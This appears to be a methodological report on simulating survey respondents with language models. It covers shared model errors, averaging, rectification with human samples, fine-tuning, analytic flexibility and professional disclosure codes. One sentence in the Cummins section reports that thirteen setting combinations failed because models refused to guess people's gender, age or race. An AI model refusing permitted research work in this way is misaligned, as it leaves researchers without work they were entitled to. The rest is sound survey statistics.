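The simplest explanation for these shared errors is that developers train on much of the same public text. Bang and colleagues think that models without web search draw on largely the same record and so miss the same information. The shared text can also mislead models in the same way. Ma and colleagues point out that the internet is full of discussion about culture but contains little representative data on what people listen to. A model can pick up the idea that opera is for the elite without learning who likes opera.

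The models were slightly worse at simulating the musical tastes of richer and better educated participants, so the complaint that training text neglects poorer and less educated people doesn't explain these results.

Developers also use similar alignment training. Ma and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for being agreeable makes them say yes too often. Their study did not test this, and Claude's reluctance to agree in the Lithuanian survey suggests that the effect, if real, varies by company. The evidence that later training makes answers less varied is firmer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that could estimate a distribution of human answers fairly well failed to reproduce it when they answered as one respondent at a time. In three model families with different training procedures, this failure grew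 with each stage of training after the first.

Training on other models' outputs is a third likely cause, since it can pass one model's mistakes to another. Outsiders have a hard time establishing how often this happens. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

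The persona can also create a shared error. One statement in the Lithuanian survey was "I don't like changes." Across 31 models, simulated employees whose profiles said that recent changes had little relevance to them were much more likely to agree, with an average correlation of −0.72 between relevance and agreement. Among real employees, the correlation was −0.14. Nearly all the models gave the same fact in the profile far too much weight.

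### What averaging does to the error

Suppose every model has the same shared error, b, plus a house effect of its own. The house effects are independent, average zero across developers and have a standard deviation of s. Averaging K models, each from a different developer, leaves b untouched because every model contains all of it. The house effects partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average is s/√K. Since the two parts are unrelated, their squares add up:

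typical error = √(b² + s²/K)

With a shared error of 4 points and house effects of 3 points, the results are as follows.

| Models averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 4.1 |
| Any number | Never below 4.0 |

Without the shared error, averaging nine models would reduce the typical error from 3 points to 1. Averaging does not remove error that the models share, which is also why polling averages are wrong when the whole industry misses in one direction.

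Using more models from one developer helps even less, because they also share that developer's house effect. If models from the same developer vary with a standard deviation of g, then with D developers and K models in total, divided equally among them, the typical error is

√(b² + s²/D + g²/K)

With g = 2, a single model has a typical error of 5.4 points. Averaging nine models from one developer reduces it to 5.0, and averaging nine from different developers reduces it to 4.2.

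If models' errors are equally large and have correlation ρ with each other, averaging K models multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). Averaging the three forecasting models, whose errors have an average correlation of 0.77, therefore reduces the typical error by about 8 percent. The reduction would be 32 percent for three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2.

In the music survey, averaging the three models' estimates would have removed little of their error. Across the 17 genres, their combined root-mean-square error would have fallen only from 29.7 points to 28.9, because about 95 percent of the squared error was common to all three.

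Bang and colleagues express the same limit as a number of respondents. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents, meaning that its average squared error equaled that of a poll of 23 randomly chosen people. Together, the 16 models would have been worth 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated, but the best combination was worth 25.

On a question that divides the public 60 to 40, a sample of 23 respondents has a typical error of 10.2 percentage points, a sample of 25 has 9.8, and a sample of 207 would have 3.4. Adding the other 15 models therefore reduced the error by less than half a point. On 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models were trained, the best model was worth 49 respondents and the best combination 50, so memorized survey results can't explain why combining models helps so little.

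### Weighting by past accuracy

If some models are more accurate than others, an equal average gives the better ones too little weight. Weighting each model by its past accuracy can correct this, but it works poorly when the weaker model repeats the stronger one's mistakes, for example when one model has a typical error of 4 points, another has a typical error of 6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

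| Weights | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Stronger model only | 4.00 |
| Equal | 4.36 |
| In inverse proportion to squared error | 4.02 |
| Best possible (86% and 14%) | 3.93 |

Weighting the models by accuracy is still slightly worse than dropping the weaker one. The best weights, which also account for the correlation, gain less than a tenth of a point. If the correlation were above 4/6, or 0.67, the weaker model should get no positive weight.

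In practice, researchers must estimate the weights from past surveys. When Bang and colleagues fitted them on six survey programs and tested them on the seventh, simple weighted averages of the top two, the top four or all 16 models were worth about 24 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. Their ranking of models barely changed between older and newer polls, so past accuracy helps in choosing among existing models. But it may not predict the accuracy of the next release, since new versions scored lower on the Lithuanian survey.

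Averaging is more useful when nobody knows which model is best, because it protects against picking a poor one. In the music survey, an equal average would have been more accurate than the OpenAI model (an error of 32.7 points) or the DeepSeek model (31.6), though less accurate than Anthropic's (24.0).

An ensemble can also help by restoring variety. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), a set of differently prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash agents matched Pew survey results better than the same model prompted to answer as an average American adult. With that single prompt, the model gave nearly the same answer in all 300 draws for each question. All the agents used the same developer's model, so the gain came from the prompts and doesn't show that house effects canceled.

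### Averaging answers or pooling samples

The averages so far combined estimates for a whole population. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead averaged the 37 models' answers for each of the 100 employees, making one composite questionnaire per person. These composites scored 0.56, lower than every individual model, the worst of which scored 0.59.

Suppose two models each simulate the same two employees answering a five-point question. The first model gives 2 and 4, and the second gives 4 and 2. Averaging the two models' answers for each employee gives 3 and 3, so the simulated employees no longer differ. Pooling the samples keeps all four answers, two 2s and two 4s, which still disagree but have the same overall mean of 3.

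Suppose each model's answers have variance v across personas, and the correlation between any two models' answers is r. Averaging K models leaves a variance of v × (r + (1 − r)/K). With r = 0.5 and 37 models, averaging removes nearly half the variance. Simulated respondents already vary too little, and averaging reduces their variation further.

Most of the collapse in the audit comes from M, the part of the score that covers the indirect link between attitudes, engagement and performance. The average scored zero on M and the best model scored almost perfectly, which accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 points between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored zero on M but still did slightly better overall than the average.

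Pooling avoids this loss, but it doesn't remove shared errors either, and the larger sample makes them look more certain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined all the models' questionnaires, 3,673 in total, and checked seven indirect links that were indistinguishable from zero among real employees. The pooled sample showed clear links for four of the seven, while a typical single model, with about 100 questionnaires, showed two.

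Pooling also makes house effects look like differences between people. If one developer's model puts support for a policy at 70 percent and another's puts it at 50, the pooled figure is 60, and the answers vary partly because the models differ. Researchers should record which model produced each answer so that they can separate this variation from differences between the simulated people.

### Adding real respondents

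People are more useful additions to a crowd of models than further models are, because chance in who happens to be in a human sample has nothing to do with a model's errors. Bang and colleagues treat a model worth r respondents as if it were r extra people. With n real respondents, the combined estimate is

(n × human result + r × model's estimate) / (n + r)

and it is worth n + r respondents. If 100 people put support at 55 percent and a model worth 23 respondents puts it at 65, the combined figure is 56.9 percent.

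The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight up to twice the correct one is, on average, better than ignoring the model. Bang and colleagues estimated each model's worth from other surveys and then pooled the model's answers with samples of 5, 20 and 100 people. Pooling reduced the average error for every combination of model and survey they tried. But they drew these people at random from published survey results, so the test did not include the biases of a real polling firm, which pooling would not remove.

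Adding a model's answers to a survey can also make some estimates worse even when it improves accuracy on average. The worst tenth of questions accounted for about half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. If a model weighted as 23 respondents missed by 33 points, as GPT-5.2 did on online degrees, it would move the result of a 100-person survey by 6 points in the wrong direction. With larger human samples, the model affects the result less, and researchers can use the people's answers to measure and correct its error instead of averaging it in.

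### What disagreement between models can reveal

If two models' estimates are 20 points apart, at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more. A wide spread is therefore a good reason to distrust any one model's figure, but it doesn't show which model is wrong. Bang and colleagues varied the weights on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra according to how far apart their estimates were, and this worked no better than fixed weights.

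A narrow spread is much less informative, because the differences between models reflect only s, not b. In the example with a shared error of 4 points, the average of nine models with house effects of 3 points would have a standard error of 1 point. A researcher who treated the models as independent measurements would report a margin of about plus or minus 2 points around a figure that is typically 4 points off.

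The squared distance between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra was just over a third of their squared distance from the real survey results. In the music survey, the three models' figures for country music were within four points of one another and all at least 30 points too high, so averaging them could not remove the error. Their figures for electronic music differed by up to nine points, and the average was almost exactly right.

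## Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Asking a few hundred people the same question can reveal an error that the models share, which comparing the models cannot. In rectification, a researcher simulates thousands of people, surveys a few hundred real ones, measures the simulation's error on those surveyed, and subtracts it from the overall result. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) links this calculation to the difference estimator, a classical tool of survey statistics.

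### An example with 500 people

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults favor a policy.

1. The model answers as 10,000 personas that represent the adult population, and 62 percent of them favor the policy.
2. A survey puts the same question to 500 randomly chosen adults, and 54 percent favor it.
3. The researcher writes a persona for each of the 500, using the same traits and prompt as in step 1, and 61 percent of these personas favor it.
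4. For the people surveyed, the simulation is therefore 61 − 54 = 7 points too high.
5. Subtracting 7 from 62 gives a corrected figure of 55 percent.

In symbols,

corrected figure = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where N is the number of personas, n is the number of people surveyed, f(x) is the simulated answer for someone with traits x, and y is a real answer, with 1 for "favor" and 0 for "oppose."

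The same sum can be written as 54 + (62 − 61) = 55, which starts from the human result and adds one point. Simulated support is one point lower among the 500 than in the whole population, which suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly too few supporters.

### How much precision the simulation adds

The variance of the corrected figure has two parts:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

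The first part is tiny with 10,000 personas, and the second depends on how much the gap between real and simulated answers varies from person to person. Using the 500 people alone would give a variance of Var(y)/n, so the correction improves precision only if the gaps vary less than the answers do.

Suppose the simulated and real answers disagree for 25 percent of the people surveyed. The gaps then have a variance of 0.25 − 0.07² = 0.245, only slightly below the real answers' variance of 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The small first term of the formula outweighs this difference, so full correction gives a slightly less precise estimate than the survey alone.

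The solution is to use only part of the adjustment:

corrected figure = human average + λ × (simulated average for all personas − simulated average for the people surveyed)

A weight λ of 0 ignores the simulation and a weight of 1 is full correction. The best weight is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

which is 0.48 in the example.

| Weight on the simulation | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
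|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 54.0% | 2.23 points | 500 |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 1.95 points | about 650 |
| 1 (full correction) | 55.0% | 2.27 points | about 480 |

The effective sample size is the number of random respondents who would give the same precision without a simulation. With a very large number of personas and a well-chosen weight, it is approximately n/(1 − R²), where n is the number of human respondents and R is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, raises the effective sample size by 4 percent. A correlation of 0.5, as in the example, raises it by 33 percent, and 0.7 raises it by 96 percent.

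Several fields have their own names for this method. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, is the general framework, and later versions choose λ from the data. Design-based supervised learning corresponds to λ = 1, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) explains. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) extends the approach to experiments, treating people as the gold standard and predictions as "potentially informative observations."

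In an experiment, the researcher corrects the treatment and control groups separately, since the model may be off by different amounts in each. A model that predicts effects twice their real size can therefore still be useful. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out how to divide $5,000 between human responses at $5 each and predictions at one cent each. The best plan spends $150 on predictions and the rest on responses from 970 people. It is about as precise as an experiment with 1,900 people, but that figure comes from artificial data in which the predictions correlate with real outcomes at roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

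### Why the developer's lean cancels

Suppose the researcher switches to another developer's model, whose estimates are ten points higher for everyone. The simulation now gives 72 percent for the 10,000 personas and 71 percent for the 500 people. The measured error is now 17 points, so the corrected estimate is still 55 percent (72 − 17). Any constant lean shifts both simulated averages equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it, whether it comes from the developer, the model, the prompt or an error that all models share.

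The lean can vary between groups. If a model is 20 points too high for Republicans and right about everyone else, the correction still works on average, because a random sample contains about the same share of Republicans as the population. In general, the average simulated answer plus the average gap (real minus simulated) equals the average real answer, however bad the simulation is. The choice of developer still affects precision, because a model that predicts individuals better leaves a smaller margin of error.

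This result depends mainly on a random sample of the target population. The personas must represent that population, and the researcher must describe the 500 people in the same way as the 10,000. The model must stay the same between the two runs. The 500 answers must not have helped to train or tune the simulation, or its error on those people will look too small.

Wei and Zhu point out that rectification does not remove survey errors caused by nonresponse and incomplete coverage. The corrected figure therefore carries the polling firm's house effect instead of the developer's. If the 500 people come from an opt-in panel that runs three points too favorable, the corrected figure will also be three points too favorable, whichever model the researcher uses.

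### Results from real surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tested four ways of simulating answers, using small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The answers were about how many calories people ate in a day, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers then corrected each simulation with 100 human answers, choosing λ from the data. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true average, before and after correction.

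| Simulation | Calories | Living standard | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 88 → 2 | 48 → 7 | 31 → 5 |
| Personas based on past answers | 82 → 4 | 50 → 4 | 20 → 8 |
| Model fine-tuned on the same survey | 7 → 3 | 34 → 2 | 63 → 3 |
| Model fine-tuned on 3,229 Pew questions | 181 → 3 | 45 → 4 | 33 → 3 |

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the simulation was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected figures were close to what the human answers alone would have given. The simulations increased the effective sample size by 14 percent at best, and usually by much less. Full correction reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43 percent on average, depending on the type of simulation.

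Wei and Zhu ran a larger test, with 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. They used more than three million census records for the simulated population. The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by 2.8 percent for opinions and 2.6 percent for health. Conventional statistical models trained on real answers increased it by about 7 to 12 percent.

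A 3 percent gain in effective sample size would rarely change a conclusion. Aaru's simulation for Heartland Forward put trust in physicians at 52.6 percent. If that were the true figure, a pollster would need about 1,420 random respondents for a margin of error small enough to show a majority. The pollster would still need about 1,380 with a simulation that provided the 3 percent gain.

Language models have an advantage on new questions, for which no earlier answers exist. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health correlated with people's answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 real answers.

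The gains are small because models are much better at predicting a question's average answer than how people differ from it. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted each question's average human answer and measured how much of the remaining variation GPT-4.1 could explain. It explained 0.10 percent with an empty persona, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with a full record of the person's earlier answers. Much of the rest was predictable in principle, since 61 percent of this variation was stable in a related survey that asked the same people the same questions twice.

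### Rectifying or pooling

Bang and colleagues' method pools the human sample with a model's estimate, which it treats as a fixed number of extra respondents. If the model is worth 23 respondents, pooling adds 23 to a sample of any size. Rectification with a 3 percent gain adds 3 to a sample of 100 and 30 to a sample of 1,000, so pooling adds more on average until the sample reaches about 770 people.

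Pooling leaves some of the model's bias in the result, so rectification is safer when a particular figure has to be right.

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) approach the same issue by asking how many simulated answers to generate. Generating too many makes the confidence interval so narrow that it misses the human result. They choose a number for which the intervals contain the human results often enough on past questions, and treat it as the number of human respondents the model is worth. A formula based on this approach gives roughly half as many respondents as Bang and colleagues' measure does for the 16 models they tested.

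When a survey has many questions, researchers must also decide how many people to ask each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses past surveys to predict which questions will have the most variable error after correction, and assigns more people to those. A wrong prediction wastes some interviews but does not bias the results, because every question still gets its own correction.

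Bang and colleagues compared two ways of using an average of 50 human answers per question. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's was equivalent to surveying 81 people per question. Asking 100 people half the questions each and simulating the other half, with the real answers in the prompt, was equivalent to surveying 72.

### Using a correction on another question

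Much of a model's error is specific to the question, so a correction measured on one question may not suit another. Subtracting 7 points, as in the example, would double the error on a policy whose support the model underestimates by 7 points.

Bang and colleagues' formulas show when a correction borrowed from another question helps. If a model's errors on two questions are typically the same size and have a correlation of ρ, subtracting the error on one question from the estimate for the other multiplies that estimate's average squared error by 2(1 − ρ). The average squared error falls by 60 percent at ρ = 0.8, stays the same at ρ = 0.5, and rises by 60 percent at ρ = 0.2.

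A correction borrowed from the whole population works well for its subgroups. For groups such as women or young voters, the models' errors correlated with their errors for the whole population at 0.68 to 0.89. Suppose a poll finds 50 percent support overall, while a model predicts 56 percent overall and 63 percent among young voters. Adding the predicted 7-point difference to the real 50 percent gives 57 percent for young voters. This step made Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as accurate as a poll of 116 members of the group, up from 27. Putting the real overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

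Applying a correction for the whole population to subgroups is riskier. When Krsteski and colleagues did this for seven subgroups in the calorie survey, the error fell for six but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) presents a method for questions on which nobody has surveyed people. The researcher runs the current model on many old questions with known human answers and records the error on each. The interval for the new question is the simulated figure plus the range that contains most of those errors, with allowances for sampling noise. When the developer releases a new model, the researcher can rerun the old questions without surveying anyone again.

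The method assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, as if it were drawn at random from the same pool. Ratings of Muslims, conservatives and other groups may form such a pool, but they would help little in estimating errors on zoning questions. Researchers can give more weight to the old questions most similar to the new one, but the guarantee weakens as the questions become less alike. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across the pool, so the intervals could repeatedly miss the true value on one subject, such as immigration.

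Tan and Zrnic tested this on the 2023 ChatGPT simulation of the American National Election Studies. They used the simulation's errors on 33 average ratings from 2016 to correct its estimates of the same 33 ratings for 2020. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained the human average 3 percent of the time. The corrected intervals, designed to contain it at least 85 percent of the time, did so 97 percent of the time. But their median width was 30 points on a 100-point scale. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of about 23 people would give an 85 percent interval of the same width.

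### Correcting more than an average

Subtracting seven points from every simulated answer shifts the average but doesn't correct variance compression, because the answers stay just as close together.

One option is to correct each answer's share separately. In Morris's zoning question, 29 percent of people answered "don't know" but none of the simulated respondents did. The correction would restore the full 29 percent, so the estimate for that answer would come entirely from the human sample.

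For numerical answers, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, extend rectification to measures such as the median, the average of the top tenth or the average of the bottom quarter. The formula has the same form as before, with the chosen measure in place of the average:

corrected measure = human measure + λ × (simulated measure for all personas − simulated measure for the people surveyed)

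With the best λ and large samples, the result is at least as precise as the human data alone. This is only approximately true in small samples, and the top tenth of a 100-person sample contains only ten people.

Each of these methods corrects an estimate and leaves the simulated answers as they were. A researcher who corrects overall support for a policy still cannot trust a table of support by age and income built from the simulated respondents. Every new quantity needs its own correction, and the simulation may help less with some than with others. In Wei and Zhu's test, gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages.

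### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on real survey answers, can improve its predictions for questions nobody has asked yet. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the two models that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned had 26 and 30 percent less error on new experiments than GPT-4o. Another method, which trains a model on how answers differ between groups, needed 53 to 69 percent less real data.

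But a fine-tuned model can still be wrong by an unknown amount. In Krsteski and colleagues' test, the model fine-tuned on an earlier round of the calorie survey missed by 7 percent, but people's answers from that earlier day missed by only 8 percent. On the Supreme Court question, which the earlier rounds had not asked, fine-tuning raised the error from 31 to 63 percent. On that question, the model fine-tuned on thousands of Pew opinion questions did no better than a model without fine-tuning, and on calories it did much worse.

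Fine-tuning can also improve one aspect of a simulation while damaging another. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, nearly eliminating variance compression. But the fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of what distinguished people's answers to particular questions as the original model did. It more often assigned variation to the wrong people, which also makes it less useful for rectification.

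When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more of the answers for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise but also more biased.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is even cheaper, and one of the most effective changes is to include real results from other questions in the same survey. On 206 questions from weekly Economist/YouGov polls, this raised Claude Fable 5.2's worth from 30 respondents to 54. Results from other pollsters in the same week raised it only to 31, and results from the previous week's Economist/YouGov poll only to 33. Part of the improvement may come from matching the pollster's results rather than public opinion, because the results in the prompt and those used for scoring came from the same sample and shared any house effect.

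Rewording the prompt can reduce the pull toward socially desirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* compared several approaches on two Llama models and GPT-4.1-mini. Neutral, third-person wording, such as "How would this respondent assess...", brought answers closer to the human survey for two of the three models. Asking for sincerity or analytical thinking did not consistently help. Most of the average improvements did not hold reliably across questions. A rewording that helps only some models also changes the gaps between them, so it could create or hide an apparent house effect.

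Other prompt changes are meant to make the simulated public less predictable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that ordinary personas follow their party too closely. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest figure. Common remedies, such as adding a life story or more randomness, weakened these correlations mainly by making each persona less consistent. When Alibaba's Qwen model answered the same questions twice, its personas were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real people asked again ten days later.

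Their alternative, published in November 2026, gives each persona a level of political engagement, value priorities, and lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. Less engaged personas disagree more often, as political scientists have found among real voters. The researchers then adjust the answers to match real survey results overall and within each party.

With this method, Qwen's personas were 95 percent as consistent as people, and their opinions on unrelated issues were only 1.1 times as strongly correlated as people's. The overall pattern of correlations still differed more from the human pattern than two human samples differed from each other, and GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partly. The last step also requires real poll results for every question. The method can make a simulated public more coherent once a pollster has measured opinion, but its percentages come from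 the poll and include any house effect the poll has.

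## What researchers should report and test before relying on a simulation

Anyone who simulates a survey has to choose a model, its settings, the personas and the prompt, and usually has several reasonable options for each. Two careful researchers can therefore start from the same question and publish different answers. Methodologists call this freedom analytic flexibility. In studies of people, it can make almost anything look statistically significant. It is more dangerous in simulations because trying another option takes minutes and costs very little.

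### One study run 252 ways

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. The study began with 85 people who had answered two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, using six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve. The other asks people to rate their gut feelings toward African-Americans and European-Americans, and is scored as the difference between the two ratings.

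Language models then answered as the same 85 people under every combination of four choices:

- the model (nine in all, seven of them from OpenAI)
- the temperature (four levels) or, for reasoning models, low or high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it answers
- the persona (no details, age and gender only, or a full profile)
- the grouping of questions (all eight together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time)

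Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a moderate negative relationship, no relationship or a strong positive one. The most accurate combination, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave a correlation of zero.

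The human correlation is uncertain because the sample had only 85 people, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulation's correlation differed from that of a half. The study therefore provides little evidence about how accurate simulations are in general. The spread between combinations is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a standard deviation of about 0.1 in a sample of 85. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37 even among the 31 usable combinations at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness. Some of the extremes may come from runs with no persona details, where a few stray answers can determine the correlation.

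Cummins also tested which choices predicted accuracy. The table shows the share of variation in accuracy that each choice explains by itself, calculated from those test results.

| What the simulation had to match | Reasoning or ordinary model | Persona detail | Question grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the questionnaires | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Spread of just-world scores | 12% | 34% | 1% |
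| Spread of gut-feeling scores | 8% | under 1% | 7% |
| Ranking of people on just-world belief | 2% | 37% | under 1% |
| Ranking of people on gut feelings | under 1% | 11% | 3% |

Persona detail mattered most for four of the five measures. But the first column only compares two types of model, so it cannot show how much the individual model or its developer contributed. It also measures the size of errors without their direction. If one model put the correlation 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, they would count as equally accurate. Seven of the nine models came from OpenAI, so the study was also not suited to detecting house effects.

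A second study repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many*, which had tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the associations between 11 survey items, such as party, church attendance and vote. The strengths of the simulated and human associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins reran the test on 500 of the participants with four newer models and 66 combinations of settings, and got correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Thirteen combinations gave no usable result because the models refused to guess people's gender, age or race.

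The best combination, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a full persona and a temperature of 1.5, had ranked in the bottom third in the first study at matching the correlation between the questionnaires. Researchers therefore can't assume that settings that worked in someone else's paper will work in their own study.

### Choosing a model after seeing the results

Suppose 47 percent of the public supports a policy, and the errors of different models center on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each model then has a 23 percent chance of showing a majority in favor. A researcher who tries ten models with independent errors has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Models share some of their errors, so the real chance would usually be lower, but trying different prompts, personas and temperatures can raise it.

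A researcher can end up choosing the prompt that gives the expected answer without being dishonest. For example, one who expects the simulation to show a majority may decide that the first three prompts were badly worded and stop at the fourth, which happens to show one. Readers of the published result will see a well-known model and a sensible prompt, but they won't know about the other three.

Choosing models by their results can also create the appearance of a house effect. If researchers drop a developer's model whenever it gives an unwelcome answer, the published simulations that use it will share a lean that the model doesn't have.

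When researchers choose the most accurate model, its measured accuracy will be partly luck. Cummins demonstrated this by splitting the 85 people into two halves and picking the combination that best matched the first half. In that half, the combination gave a correlation of 0.169, almost identical to the human figure of 0.165. In the second half, it gave −0.02, while the human figure was 0.357. In the second study, which had 500 people, accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Researchers should therefore choose a model on one set of human data and report its accuracy on another, and both sets need to be large.

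### What each safeguard catches

Preregistration, or publishing a plan before generating any answers, guards against choosing methods after seeing the results. Cummins recommends stating what the simulation is for, which human benchmark it will be compared with and how accuracy will be measured. The plan should also name the exact model and prompt. But preregistration offers less protection here than in a survey, because a researcher can run a simulation ten times in secret and then register the version that worked. Few could afford to do that with a national survey.

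Testing on outcomes that have not happened yet closes much of that gap, because nobody can tune a simulation to an unknown result. It also rules out training-data leakage. Verasight did this by freezing its Senate forecasts before the election.

Recording exact versions helps researchers detect version drift. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) lists what another team would need to repeat the work: the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts, any system-wide instructions, and settings such as the temperature and number of runs. The report was written by a task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. It also suggests rerunning a fixed set of inputs from time to time. This matters because a model's answers can change while its version date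 stays the same, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in 2024.

Repeating the study on models from several developers shows whether a result depends on one model or one developer. A crossed design with at least two models per developer can separate model effects from developer effects.

Researchers can make selective reporting visible by showing every result. They usually do this with a specification curve, a chart that orders the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Readers should not treat the spread of results as a margin of error, because adding a few foolish combinations of choices would widen it. The chart should also include failures, since in Cummins's second study the typical combination produced complete answers for only 338 of the 500 people.

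Researchers should compare a simulation with a simple baseline to see whether the question was easy to predict. A simulation that can't beat the baseline adds nothing. For opinion surveys, the baseline might be the previous poll's result or a table of answers by party and age. For correlations between questionnaires, Cummins suggests a method that needs no simulated people. It converts each statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then uses the similarity between statements to predict how closely the answers will be related.

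Only human data can reveal an error that models share, so the final claim should rest on a human sample, with or without rectification. Cummins concludes that if researchers need people to check a simulation, they might do better to survey more people instead. This objection is strong for a single question, where language models have typically increased the effective sample size by only about 3 percent. It is weaker when a team can check a simulation once and then use it for hundreds of similar decisions that would never have justified a survey.

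### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. Under the amended code, simulated respondents are not "participants," and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey." Heartland Forward published its simulated *Maternal Health Poll* before this change, and that title would now conflict with the code.

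The table compares what researchers must disclose immediately about a poll and about simulated responses.

| Subject | Poll of people | Simulated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and researcher | Names of both | Names of both |
| Questions | Exact wording | Exact wording |
| Source of the answers | How the firm found people, and who supplied the list or panel | How the researcher generated the responses |
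| Number | Human responses | Human responses, even if there are none |
| Checks | Steps taken to ensure data quality | The same, plus any human oversight or validation of the AI |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error, if the sample is random | The limitations of the design and the AI tools |

The third row has a gap that matters for house effects. A pollster that rents a panel must name the supplier. The closest counterpart in a simulation is the language model's developer, but the code does not explicitly require researchers to name the developer, the model or the version. The code does require them to name the software when AI sorts people's written answers into categories.

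Rothschild and colleagues list the model's name and version among the "enhanced" disclosures they urge journals to require. Their sample statement for a study with 500 simulated responses includes the warning that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses" and has blanks for the name of the simulation product and a link to earlier validation work. But it mentions large language models only in general, with no blank for the name of the one used. A simulation firm could therefore follow the sample exactly without telling readers which company's model generated the responses.

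The rules are more useful for samples that mix people and AI. In March 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute released a poll of 373 people and 114 AI agents. It was one of the cases that led 50+1 to write a policy on simulated polls. Under AAPOR's code, such a release must disclose that some participants were not human and state how many were. If the agents' result was 10 points too high and all participants were weighted equally, the agents would raise the combined result by 2.3 points.

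Outside the United States, many market researchers follow the ICC/ESOMAR (2025) code, which the International Chamber of Commerce publishes with ESOMAR, a global research association. The code makes researchers responsible for their work whatever technology they use, and clients responsible for hiring contractors who comply. It also requires researchers to tell the public when they have used synthetic data or AI, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

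A company that builds digital twins from an old survey may be using the answers in a way that participants never expected. *Code in Action*, from the market research trade group Insights Association, therefore advises researchers to cover such uses when they ask for consent.

The British polling industry regulates itself through disclosure. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* describes its purpose as giving readers the information to judge polls for themselves, and leaves them to decide on the merits of particular methods. One rule requires published polls to name the client. PoliticsHome reported on a dispute over three polls for Reform UK that the *Times* and the *Telegraph* published without mentioning the party.

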